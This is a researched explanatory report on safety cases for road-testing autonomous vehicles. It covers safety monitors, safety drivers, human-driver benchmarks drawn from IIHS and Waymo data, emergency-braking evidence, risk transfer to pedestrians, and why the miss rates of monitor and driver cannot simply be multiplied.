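# Can a safety monitor and a trained safety driver be shown to be safer than an unassisted human driver, and certified?

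## The test car, its monitor and its safety driver

Road testing is the stage of development at which a company or university lets unfinished driving software, here called "experimental software", control a car in ordinary traffic. A monitor and a safety driver protect other road users from the software's mistakes. The monitor is a separate, simpler computer system that checks the software's commands and can block or replace them. The safety driver is a trained person in the test car who watches and takes over when necessary. The "combined system" is the software, monitor and safety driver assessed together. The benchmark is an unassisted human driver, a person driving with neither automation nor a monitor.

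Testing with a safety driver is ordinary practice, and some places require it by law. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's motor vehicle department, calls them the most comprehensive in the country. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver aboard, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle. Nuro and Uber began tests without a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). This section covers the earlier phase, with a safety driver still in the seat.

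### One test drive

Published accounts tend to cover one part of a test drive each, and the sequence below joins several of them.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, recommends that the crew inspect the tyres, lights and sensors before the car moves. At least once a day, a test manager should brief them on the route, the weather, the software's known limitations and any changes to it since their last trip. For early testing, AVSC wants two people in the car, so that the safety driver can focus on safety while a co-driver helps to watch the systems. It also rules out phones, food and headphones, and recommends a baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours.

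Once the safety driver switches on the experimental software, it runs in a loop. It builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), predicts how other road users will move, plans a path for the next few seconds and turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some cars limit these commands. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a research van at the Technical University of Munich whose public-road mode caps speed, acceleration, braking and steering rate. A second mode, only for closed testing areas, lifts most of the caps and allows up to 130 km/h. Such caps are useful but crude, since a car can hit a pedestrian at a permitted speed, so a full monitor has to compare each command with the scene around the car.

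*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety monitor for an autonomous race car. The monitor sits between the planning software and the controller that moves the wheels and brakes, and the planner's output cannot bypass it. At every time step, the planner must supply a path for normal driving and an emergency path that brings the car to a stop. The monitor checks that both paths avoid collisions and stay within the available tyre grip, the car's physical limits and the rules in force. If either path fails, the car follows the emergency path from the previous time step, which already passed these checks. Stahl and colleagues tested the design on 32 artificial scenarios and on logged data from a real race car, but not in traffic.

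Other monitors hand control to the driver. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses Route 25, a Portuguese project, as its test case. The project's monitor tracks speed, steering angle and steering rate. When one of these passes a preset threshold, the monitor can disengage the driving software and notify the driver. Unlike the race-car monitor, which can stop the car by itself, a monitor that disengages the software requires the driver to take over, so the safety of the combined system depends on how quickly the driver responds.

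The machine part of this takes a small fraction of a second. *DriveVer* (2026), a compact neural network that scores and corrects planned paths, needs 80 milliseconds per check. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 metres in that time. The planner in *VisioPath* (2025) has a built-in check that examines the next 3 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second for any moment when the car would be less than 2 seconds from a collision or less than half a metre from a vehicle it is passing. Neither figure comes from an independent monitor on a public road, so they give only an order of magnitude.

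The safety driver watches for problems that the machines have not flagged. AVSC divides the job into anticipating a failure and controlling the car when one occurs. The driver takes over by turning the steering wheel or by pressing a pedal or a disengage button. In the Munich van, manual input overrides the software's steering, braking and acceleration. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the same controls in test cars in Las Vegas, although there the safety driver was watching over a human who drove by remote link.

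The measured length of a takeover depends on when timing starts. Under California's rule, timing runs from the moment the car alerts the test driver to a failure until the driver has manual control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports that companies filed with the state for September 2014 to November 2015 and found a mean of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz. A car at 50 km/h travels between 11 and 12 metres in that time. Individual times varied widely, and at Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation (0.90 seconds) was larger than the mean. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite means from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds in the test records of four manufacturers, and an average of 2.72 seconds across published studies, with a long tail of slow responses. They attribute some of the difference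 to how driving simulators differ from real cars.

The California mean of 0.83 seconds doesn't include perception time. When the software makes a mistake and no alert sounds, the safety driver must first notice the mistake, which takes additional time and is harder than responding to it.

After the drive, the crew reports to the engineers. AVSC asks for a record of every unplanned takeover and a discussion of any situation that was new to the crew. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts a recording whenever it raises a safety flag. Developers use these recordings to find and correct faults they did not know about.

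### Why faulty software is on the road at all

Those recordings are much of the reason for the drive. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Philip Koopman (2019) pointed out that the developers of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 were running it to find and fix defects. They should have expected defects, which is why such a car carries a safety driver. Koopman argued that forbidding road tests of imperfect software would basically outlaw road testing at this stage.

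Dixit and colleagues observe that the companies in California wanted as much data as they could safely gather, so they were not strictly trying to minimise takeovers. The Munich team picks road situations at the limit of what its software can do, because the team learns little from easy driving. Karle and colleagues admit that this contradicts the usual measure of success, a long distance without a takeover. These practices make a raw count of takeovers poor evidence that a car is either safe or unsafe.

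AVSC expects developers to use simulation and closed tracks before testing on public roads, and the Munich team draws on a library of more than 16,000 recorded and synthetic scenarios. This is not enough, partly because a simulated car differs from a real one. Karle and colleagues checked how well the van's laser measurements lined up with its camera images. At the edge of the image, the mismatch was 2.9 per cent of the image width with the van standing still, 5.2 per cent at 30 km/h and 6.8 per cent at 50 km/h, partly because the sensors do not fire at the same instant. They present this as a gap between the real van and its digital copy.

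However, a closed track would reveal that fault, so it is more an argument for testing real cars than for testing on public roads. The stronger reason to use public roads is that nobody can list in advance everything that happens in traffic. Aslam and colleagues call testing every conceivable scenario infeasible, and cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres. Whatever the right number, ordinary traffic produces the rare cases that developers fail to imagine. Testing there also exposes people who never agreed to take part, so the protections have to work while the software is still faulty.

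### Errors, misses and false interventions

A dangerous error is an action or omission of the experimental software that leads to a crash unless something intervenes. Many takeovers correct less serious errors. Google reported 69 cases in which its test drivers took control because safe operation required it, and then simulated what would have happened if they had not. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 would have ended in a collision. In the other 56, the software made mistakes such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians, but would not have hit anyone on those occasions. The count of 13 depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other people on the road would have reacted.

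The monitor and the safety driver each have their own miss rate, which is the share of dangerous errors they fail to correct. If the software makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor corrects 90, the monitor's miss rate is 10 per cent. A false intervention is one that was not needed, and it may itself cause harm, for instance if the car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind.

Making a monitor stricter lowers its miss rate but usually causes more unnecessary interventions. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) write in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that the machine should take control whenever necessary, and only then. They add that simply stopping can be risky, as in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

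All these rates hold only for the roads, speeds, weather and light for which a system is approved, known as its operational design domain. Hans and Adamy's cars in Las Vegas drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. A miss rate from those streets would not apply to a wet motorway at night.

The industry also sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2 the human driver still has to monitor the road, according to *J3018 201503* (2015), an early road-test guideline from SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels. At Level 3 the system drives and a person takes over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operating conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could. The level describes the intended product, so a prototype Level 4 car may still need a safety driver. The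 later version of the guideline, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers prototypes of Levels 3 to 5 with a safety driver aboard.

Stahl and colleagues and Törngren and colleagues use "supervisor" to mean a machine, but Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use it to mean the person in the car. A "supervisor failure" could therefore be a programming fault or a tired driver. From here on, "monitor" means the machine and "safety driver" means the person, whichever word a source uses.

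### Three claims

A developer defends a test programme with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman and Osyk set three conditions for a credible one. The safety driver must be alert and able to respond in time, the driver must handle the failure adequately, and the failures must be of a kind that a person can effectively supervise. These conditions cover a system made up of a human and the driving software. Adding a monitor requires further conditions for the monitor itself and for what happens when it and the driver act at the same time.

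Any of three claims could be false: that a test car with a safety monitor and a trained safety driver is safer than an unassisted human driver, that this can be shown, and that the system can be certified.

Most basically, the combined system must be safer than an unassisted human driver in the same operating conditions. It won't be if too many dangerous errors get past both the monitor and the safety driver. Even if few do, false interventions can cause enough crashes to cancel the safety benefit.

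Even if a test car with a monitor and a trained safety driver is safer than an unassisted human driver, this has to be shown before harm is done, and safe driving alone is slow to prove it. In the period that Dixit and colleagues studied, the companies drove 460,097 miles in automated mode in California without a death. The state's roads saw about one death per 108 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.004 deaths over the same distance, so a record without deaths was almost certain whether the test cars were somewhat safer than people or a good deal more dangerous. Evidence about fatal crashes therefore has to come from other sources, such as tests of the separate parts or data on less serious events, and each of these requires assumptions.

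The remaining claim is that an authority can certify the arrangement. To do so, it needs something definite to approve, but experimental software changes constantly, and AVSC's daily briefings exist partly to tell crews what is new. Stahl and colleagues propose that the authority rely instead on the monitor, which is simple enough for established methods of approval and can stay the same while the software behind it changes. The authority would still have to assess the safety driver, whose performance no software standard covers. California's new rules require manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case covering operations as well as hardware and software, and this could include the driver.

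## Which human driver is the benchmark

The claim that a test car is safer than an unassisted human driver is well defined only if it specifies the driver, the car, the roads, the harm and the people who suffer it, because changing any of these can change the answer. A complete claim might be that, within their operating conditions, the car, monitor and safety driver together have fewer injury crashes per mile than a sober, attentive person driving the same car on the same roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists are no worse off.

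Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a comparison that would favor the developer. A new car with advanced safety equipment drives on empty city streets in fair weather. The developer compares it with the average driver, who has a 12-year-old car with fewer safety features, also drives on dangerous secondary roads and in snow, and is sometimes drunk. Road type alone makes a large difference. They note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on highways outside the interstate system as on the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

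The usual benchmark is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. It is popular largely because police record crashes and governments estimate mileage for all drivers together. Britain's law on automated vehicles uses a stricter benchmark, the careful and competent driver. Nobody records the mileage of careful drivers separately, so this driver usually has to be a model. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, built a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. Waymo's software was better than the model at avoiding crashes in simulation, according to the news site techyes.

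A road test also allows a closer comparison, with the same person driving the same car by hand over the same route. Any difference then comes from the experimental software and the change in the person's job. This benchmark is harder to beat than the average driver, because a company that follows AVSC's recommendations has a rested person without a phone at the wheel. But one company's safety drivers crash too rarely when driving by hand to give a reliable crash rate.

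### One set of crashes, several verdicts

The best independent data on the average-driver benchmark come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The result shows how much the benchmark matters, but it does not measure a test car with a safety driver, because Waymo's cars had nobody in the driver's seat.

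The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different kinds of incidents. During those years, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including a scraped bumper. Human drivers fail to report over half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues first removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 incidents across all companies. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person in an ordinary car would or might have reported 22 per cent of them to the police.

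Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. The human benchmark was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, over about 222 billion miles. It excluded interstates and freeways, where the driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. The crash rate was 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The table gives crashes per million miles under several definitions, all calculated from the counts and mileage that Teoh and colleagues published. The 7.45 in the top row is their count of 372 driverless Waymo contacts divided by Waymo's mileage.

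| What counts | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact (Waymo) against police-reported crashes (human) | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| The same, San Francisco only | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| The same, Austin only | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
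| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0.02 | too few miles to tell |

Comparing every Waymo contact with only the human crashes that reached the police would be unfair, so the researchers read each Waymo report and judged whether the crash was serious enough to be reportable. To check these judgements, they looked at whether the company's report mentioned police involvement. It did for 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 per cent of those they had judged too minor, so their sorting was at least roughly right.

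The choice of roads matters almost as much. Human drivers in Phoenix had 4.63 reported crashes per million miles, nearly twice the rate in San Francisco. One possible reason is that Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage, while California's was $1,000. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35 per cent below that of human drivers there, but 66 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix. However, weighting the human rates by where Waymo actually drove only changes its overall advantage from 68 per cent to 67. The Austin figure rests on two crashes and is weak evidence either way.

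Waymo does better on injuries than on crashes in general, partly because its cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. A test car always has at least a safety driver aboard, so it doesn't have this advantage. At the average human driver's rate, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's mileage, so a fleet exactly that safe would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording none.

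Waymo's own analyses cover more driving. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the company's research on more than 220 million miles found 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. By September Waymo's figure was 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The larger sample also helps in estimating cyclist crashes. Waymo has reported 85 per cent fewer crashes that injured a cyclist, or 39 fewer than its human benchmark predicts. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes, and their margin of error ran from 62 per cent fewer than human drivers to well over three times as many.

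The main criticism of the IIHS benchmark is that the average driver is a low standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average includes distracted, tired and impaired people, so the result may not hold against an attentive, sober driver. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point, and add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a car "safe". They defend the average because it reflects how people actually drive and researchers can calculate it quickly.

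Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects instead that the study counts only collisions, leaving out cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, argues in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

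The police data do not allow a row for careful drivers, but to match Waymo, such drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. Care cannot prevent every crash. In 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and the researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause of only 10. Waymo would therefore probably still do better than a somewhat stricter benchmark, but a test car that crashed 10 or 20 per cent less often than the average driver might easily crash more often than a careful one.

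People also disagree about how much safer than a human driver an automated car should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised a 10 per cent improvement as enough to justify deployment. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance might take a hundredfold improvement. On the IIHS figures, Waymo is about 3.2 times as safe for reportable crashes and 5.3 times for injury crashes, so it reaches the lower of Liu's levels only for injury crashes.

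### What a monitor adds to a human driver

A test car differs from an ordinary car in two ways at once, since it has a monitor and it has experimental software. To keep their effects apart, it helps to separate three arrangements:

- **A:** a person drives alone.
- **B:** the same person drives by hand, and a monitor can intervene.
- **C:** the experimental software drives, with a monitor and a safety driver.

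The most widespread monitor in arrangement B is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which monitors the road ahead and brakes if the driver fails to. The largest body of evidence on it comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the American road safety agency, NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1 per cent less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3 per cent. AEB has improved, from a reduction of 44 per cent in older versions to 53 per cent in newer ones.

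PARTS mostly had no mileage for individual cars, so its main method uses crashes that AEB should not affect to estimate how much each group of cars is driven. If cars with AEB have just as many of those crashes but far fewer rear-end ones, AEB probably explains the difference. A later PARTS study of two vehicle classes used actual mileage, and NHTSA's *PARTS* puts the reduction in rear-end crashes at 50 per cent by mileage and 48 per cent by the older method.

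These figures apply only to crashes in which the driver hit the car ahead. In the four cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, two-vehicle crashes of this kind made up about 11 per cent of human crash involvements, so halving them would cut the total by only 5 or 6 per cent. Insurance data suggest a larger overall effect. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found a 13 per cent drop in the rate of property damage claims for cars with AEB.

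Protection for people outside the car is much weaker. In the PARTS data, pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5 per cent. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes an earlier study that found a larger reduction in pedestrian crashes, 27 per cent, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of those that hit the vehicle ahead on curves, on wintry roads, and when the driver was older. This suggests where to look for problems, though it does not measure how well AEB works in these cases. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 that the motoring organisation AAA had tested four 2026 models and found gaps in crash prevention at intersections.

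The PARTS data showed which cars had AEB, but not whether it was switched on, so the effect of a working system may be larger than the published figures. The evidence that B is safer than A is strong for rear-end crashes, modest for pedestrian crashes in daylight, and poor for those in the dark.

### Why the benefit does not carry over to experimental software

Even if a human driver with a monitor (B) is safer than a human driver alone, a test car with a monitor and a trained person (C) might not be, because the monitor in C corrects a different driver.

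Suppose that in A, a person driving alone makes four errors per million miles that end in a crash, and that in B, a monitor prevents half of them, leaving two. Suppose also that in C, experimental software makes 100 dangerous errors over the same distance, and the monitor and safety driver together correct 95, leaving five crashes. C is then less safe than A, even though its protections miss only 5 per cent of errors, compared with 50 per cent in B. These numbers are invented, but any comparison of C with A requires knowing how often the software fails as well as how well the protections work.

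The AEB figures may not apply to C. They describe how often AEB rescues human drivers, who typically brake late because they were looking elsewhere. Experimental software may instead fail to recognise a pedestrian, or brake hard for no reason, and a system built to catch late braking might do little about either. The person's job also changes from driving to supervising. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising automation can wear down attention, and that many drivers trust it too much. That warning concerns ordinary owners of partially automated cars, and training may help, but B offers no evidence on this because the person in B is still driving.

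Koopman and Widen describe a related trap they call a "risk subsidy". A company fits its cars with AEB, which makes them safer, and then adds automation, which makes them somewhat less safe. If the loss is smaller than the gain, the company can truthfully report that its automated cars crash less than the average fleet, in which many cars lack AEB. But the same cars would crash even less with the automation off.

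They point to an analysis by Goodall (2023) as a possible real case. Early adopters of an automation feature that needed constant supervision had an estimated crash rate 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off, after adjustment. The same cars were reportedly still much safer than the American fleet as a whole. The feature was a consumer product and its users were not trained safety drivers, so the 11 per cent figure cannot be applied to road tests. The analysis does show why the choice between A and B matters.

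A developer should therefore compare C with both. C has to beat A to support the claim that it is safer than an unassisted driver. Comparing C with B shows how much risk the experiment adds, because the company could always have the safety driver drive the same car by hand with the monitor on. Police statistics mix A and B, since some of the human drivers in the IIHS benchmark had AEB and some did not. Even a perfect version of that benchmark would not be enough to judge C, because companies do not have to publish the miles they drive with a safety driver, and outsiders need those miles to calculate a crash rate.

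### Who bears the risk

Even if C has fewer crashes than A overall, some people may be worse off. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They quote Goodall's example of an automated car that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. People may reject such a car even though it saves 900 lives on balance. They also cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, under which no category of road user should face more harm even if total harm falls.

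The AEB figures show how this could happen in a road test. Suppose that human drivers on some route have 100 rear-end crashes and 10 pedestrian crashes over a given distance, and that experimental software would cause 50 per cent more of each, 150 and 15. Suppose also, generously, that AEB works as well on the software's mistakes as on people's, and leave out the safety driver. AEB then cuts the rear-end crashes to about 76 and the pedestrian crashes to about 14. The total falls from 110 to 90, an improvement of 18 per cent, while pedestrian crashes rise by more than a third. A safety driver who was especially good at catching the software's errors around pedestrians could reverse that rise, but we could not tell from the total alone whether that had happened.

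The transfer is harder to defend because pedestrians on the test route have not consented to it and usually do not know that a test is under way. The safety driver, by contrast, has taken a paid job, and the company expects to profit from what it learns. Comparing crashes per mile also ignores that most test miles are extra miles. If the company cancelled the test, the car would probably not be driven, so even a test car exactly as safe as a human driver adds a little risk for the people on its route. Teoh and colleagues raise a similar concern about robotaxis, whose benefits could shrink or reverse if they put more traffic on the road.

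Defenders of testing reply that it will save lives later. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios. If automated cars eventually prevented a tenth of such deaths, they would save more than 3,600 lives a year, and bringing that benefit forward by even a few months could outweigh considerable harm during testing. Waymo has strengthened this argument since the Tempe crash in 2018 by going from test cars to a service with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

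Koopman and Widen object that this asks today's road users to accept a risk for the sake of future road users. They add that future benefits should count for less because they come later and may never come. A bad test can also delay those benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash involving an Uber test car and another involving a Cruise robotaxi were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

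The prospect of later benefits is a serious argument for allowing some risk, but it doesn't show that a test car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the car is that safe for every group on the road, the developer hardly needs to appeal to later benefits. A developer who does need them should say how much extra risk the test involves and who would bear it, so that an authority can decide whether to allow it.

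## How the risks of software, monitor and driver combine

A dangerous error leads to a crash only if both the monitor and the safety driver fail to correct it. A test car can also crash because one of them intervened when nothing was wrong, or for a reason that has nothing to do with the software's errors, such as another driver running into the back of it. The crash rate of the combined system is the sum of these:

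Crash rate = (E × m × d) + F + O

- **E** is the number of dangerous errors the experimental software makes per million miles.
- **m** is the monitor's miss rate.
- **d** is the safety driver's miss rate on the errors that the monitor missed.
- **F** is the number of crashes per million miles that false interventions cause.
- **O** is the number of crashes per million miles from other causes.

Most of the difficulty lies in d, the driver's miss rate on dangerous errors that the monitor missed. It is different from the driver's miss rate on all dangerous errors, because the errors that get past the monitor may be unusually hard. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the monitor or the driver reacts first. Multiplying the driver's miss rate on all dangerous errors by the monitor's miss rate on those the driver missed also gives the share that both miss.

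The human benchmark includes crashes like those counted in O, which are easy to forget because no part of the test car is at fault. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) exclude accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid, and warn that a comparison with accident statistics has to allow for this exclusion.

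### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unassisted human driver has 4 crashes per million miles. Over the same distance, the experimental software makes 1,000 dangerous errors. The monitor misses 1 per cent of them, or 10, and the safety driver misses 10 per cent of those, which results in one crash. False interventions cause 0.5 crashes and other causes account for 2. The combined system therefore has 3.5 crashes per million miles, fewer than the unassisted driver.

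Now suppose that the driver misses 40 per cent of the errors that get past the monitor, because those situations are hard for both. Four errors then end in a crash instead of one, and the total is 6.5, over 60 per cent worse than the benchmark.

To find the break-even point, set the total equal to 4:

(1,000 × 0.01 × d) + 0.5 + 2 = 4

This gives 10d = 1.5, so the driver can miss at most 15 per cent of the errors that get past the monitor. This is hard to check on the road, because there are only 10 such errors per million miles. To tell a 10 per cent miss rate from a 15 per cent one, a developer would need to see roughly a hundred or more of them, which would take about 10 million miles of testing. Staging the errors on a track or in a simulator would be quicker, but the developer would have to know which errors to stage.

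The other two factors have the same margin. If the driver misses 10 per cent, the software could make up to 1,500 dangerous errors, or the monitor could miss up to 1.5 per cent. If someone switches the monitor off, its miss rate is 100 per cent. The three factors also affect one another. For instance, Koopman and Osyk note that people's ability to supervise the software changes with how often the software fails, but not in proportion.

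False interventions can happen at any moment, not only when the software has made an error. The 0.5 crashes in the example might come from 500 unnecessary interventions, of which one in a thousand ends in a crash. Suppose the developer makes the monitor stricter and halves its miss rate to 0.5 per cent. With a driver who misses 10 per cent, this prevents half a crash per million miles, but the developer gains nothing if the stricter monitor also doubles the crashes from false interventions. With a driver who misses 40 per cent, the same change prevents two crashes and is well worth making. The best setting for the monitor therefore depends on how good the driver is.

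*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that fit this calculation. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and availability cost is what the system loses when the monitor stops it. If a developer publishes only the safety gain, readers may not be able to tell whether the monitor constantly stops the car.

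Popov and colleagues use a much more detailed model, for a car without a safety driver. They divide driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going fast and whether it must brake for a hazard. They use recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. They then vary the chance that the car overlooks a hazard and the chance that it responds badly, with separate failure rates for hazards it detects on time and those it detects late.

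In their experiments, the result depended mostly on the failure rate after a timely detection. The failure rate after a late detection made almost no difference, even when it was up to a thousand times as high, because they assumed that the car overlooked a hazard at most once in 10,000 times. For a test car whose unfinished software often overlooks hazards, the failure rate after a late detection would matter a great deal.

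They also concede that some of the inputs, such as how often a hazard turns into an accident, may be impossible to measure accurately. Once there is enough driving data to measure the accident rate directly, putting the same data through the model would give a less certain estimate than measuring it directly. This kind of calculation is therefore most useful before the driving has been done, to work out how good each part needs to be.

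### Why separate miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

A developer might test the monitor on a set of dangerous errors, test the safety driver on the same set, and multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both miss an error. This is correct only if their failures are independent, meaning that the driver is no more likely to miss an error when the monitor has missed it.

The next table shows how the tests of the monitor and the driver could both be accurate, yet multiplying their failure rates could still give the wrong combined risk. It splits the 1,000 errors of the worked example into 900 ordinary ones and 100 hard ones, which might involve pedestrians on unlit streets. Within each group, the monitor and the driver fail independently.

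| Type of error | Number | Monitor misses | Driver would miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1 | 56 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 100 | 9 | 44 | 3.96 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 4.02 |

Of 1,000 errors, the monitor misses 1 per cent and the driver 10 per cent, so there would be one crash if their misses were independent. There are four, because nine of the ten errors that the monitor misses are also hard for the driver. Nearly all the remaining crashes also harm one group of people, in this case pedestrians at night.

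The IIHS result for pedestrian emergency braking on unlit roads is some evidence that these systems and human drivers have difficulty in the same conditions, since people also have trouble seeing pedestrians there.

Engineers met the same problem in software decades ago. They hoped that two programs written by separate teams for the same task would fail on different occasions. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews the experiments, which showed that engineers cannot assume this. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand times will generally fail together more often than once in a million. This is because some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. If the first program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

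The correct formula for the chance that both fail has an extra term:

P(both fail) = (m × driver's miss rate on all errors) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. It is zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly, which a designer should aim for. In the table, the product is 0.001 and the covariance is 0.003, so the shared difficulty accounts for three of the four crashes. A covariance of 0.0005 would use up the whole margin below the benchmark. Littlewood and Rushby note that the covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

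Even a correct estimate may stop being correct when the software changes, because the monitor's miss rate depends on which errors the software makes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) describe as "illusory" the solution of measuring the monitor's miss rate once and multiplying it by the failure rate of each new version of the software. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages of training. They recorded its trips without a monitor, then replayed them with a lidar-based monitor that could brake during the last 2 seconds before each crash. Further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the network and monitor together less safe while making the network alone safer.

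The table shows how this can happen. Suppose that training removes 500 of the 900 ordinary errors and none of the hard ones. The software then makes half as many dangerous errors, but the number that both monitor and driver miss barely changes, from 4.02 to 3.99. The monitor's miss rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, although the monitor itself is unchanged. Suppose instead that training leaves only 200 ordinary errors but raises the hard ones from 100 to 150. The total then falls from 1,000 errors to 350, but the resulting crashes rise from four to six.

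*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a milder case in robotics. It examined AI models that judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task, such as placing a cube in a tray. As the robot improved, the models missed fewer failures per attempt but a larger share of the failures that remained. The miss rate can therefore rise even as the system improves overall, so a rate measured on an earlier version of the software may be too low for the current one.

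Terrosi and colleagues left crashes caused by false interventions out of their simulation, but they expect such crashes to depend on the software too. A network might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, which could cause a crash if another car is close behind.

### The argument from different sensors

A well-known attempt to justify multiplying risks comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance and responding properly to danger. The rules help only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly, so the researchers also had to argue that dangerous perception mistakes would happen only about once in a billion hours. Testing that directly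 would take over a billion hours of driving.

One proposal is to use three separate perception systems, which might be based on cameras, radar and lidar, and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a dangerous mistake only if at least two systems are wrong together. The systems need not be fully independent, but the calculation assumes that any two fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were. If each system misses a danger with probability p, the chance that a given pair both miss it is at most cp². There are three pairs, so the chance that the majority misses it is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to "ghosts", when the car perceives a danger that isn't there, so the chance of either mistake is at most 6cp².

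With c equal to 1, each system can be wrong about once in 80,000 cases and the majority will still be wrong only once in a billion. The developer then needs on the order of 100,000 test examples instead of a billion. If the systems are somewhat dependent, with c equal to 4, the developer needs only about twice as many examples.

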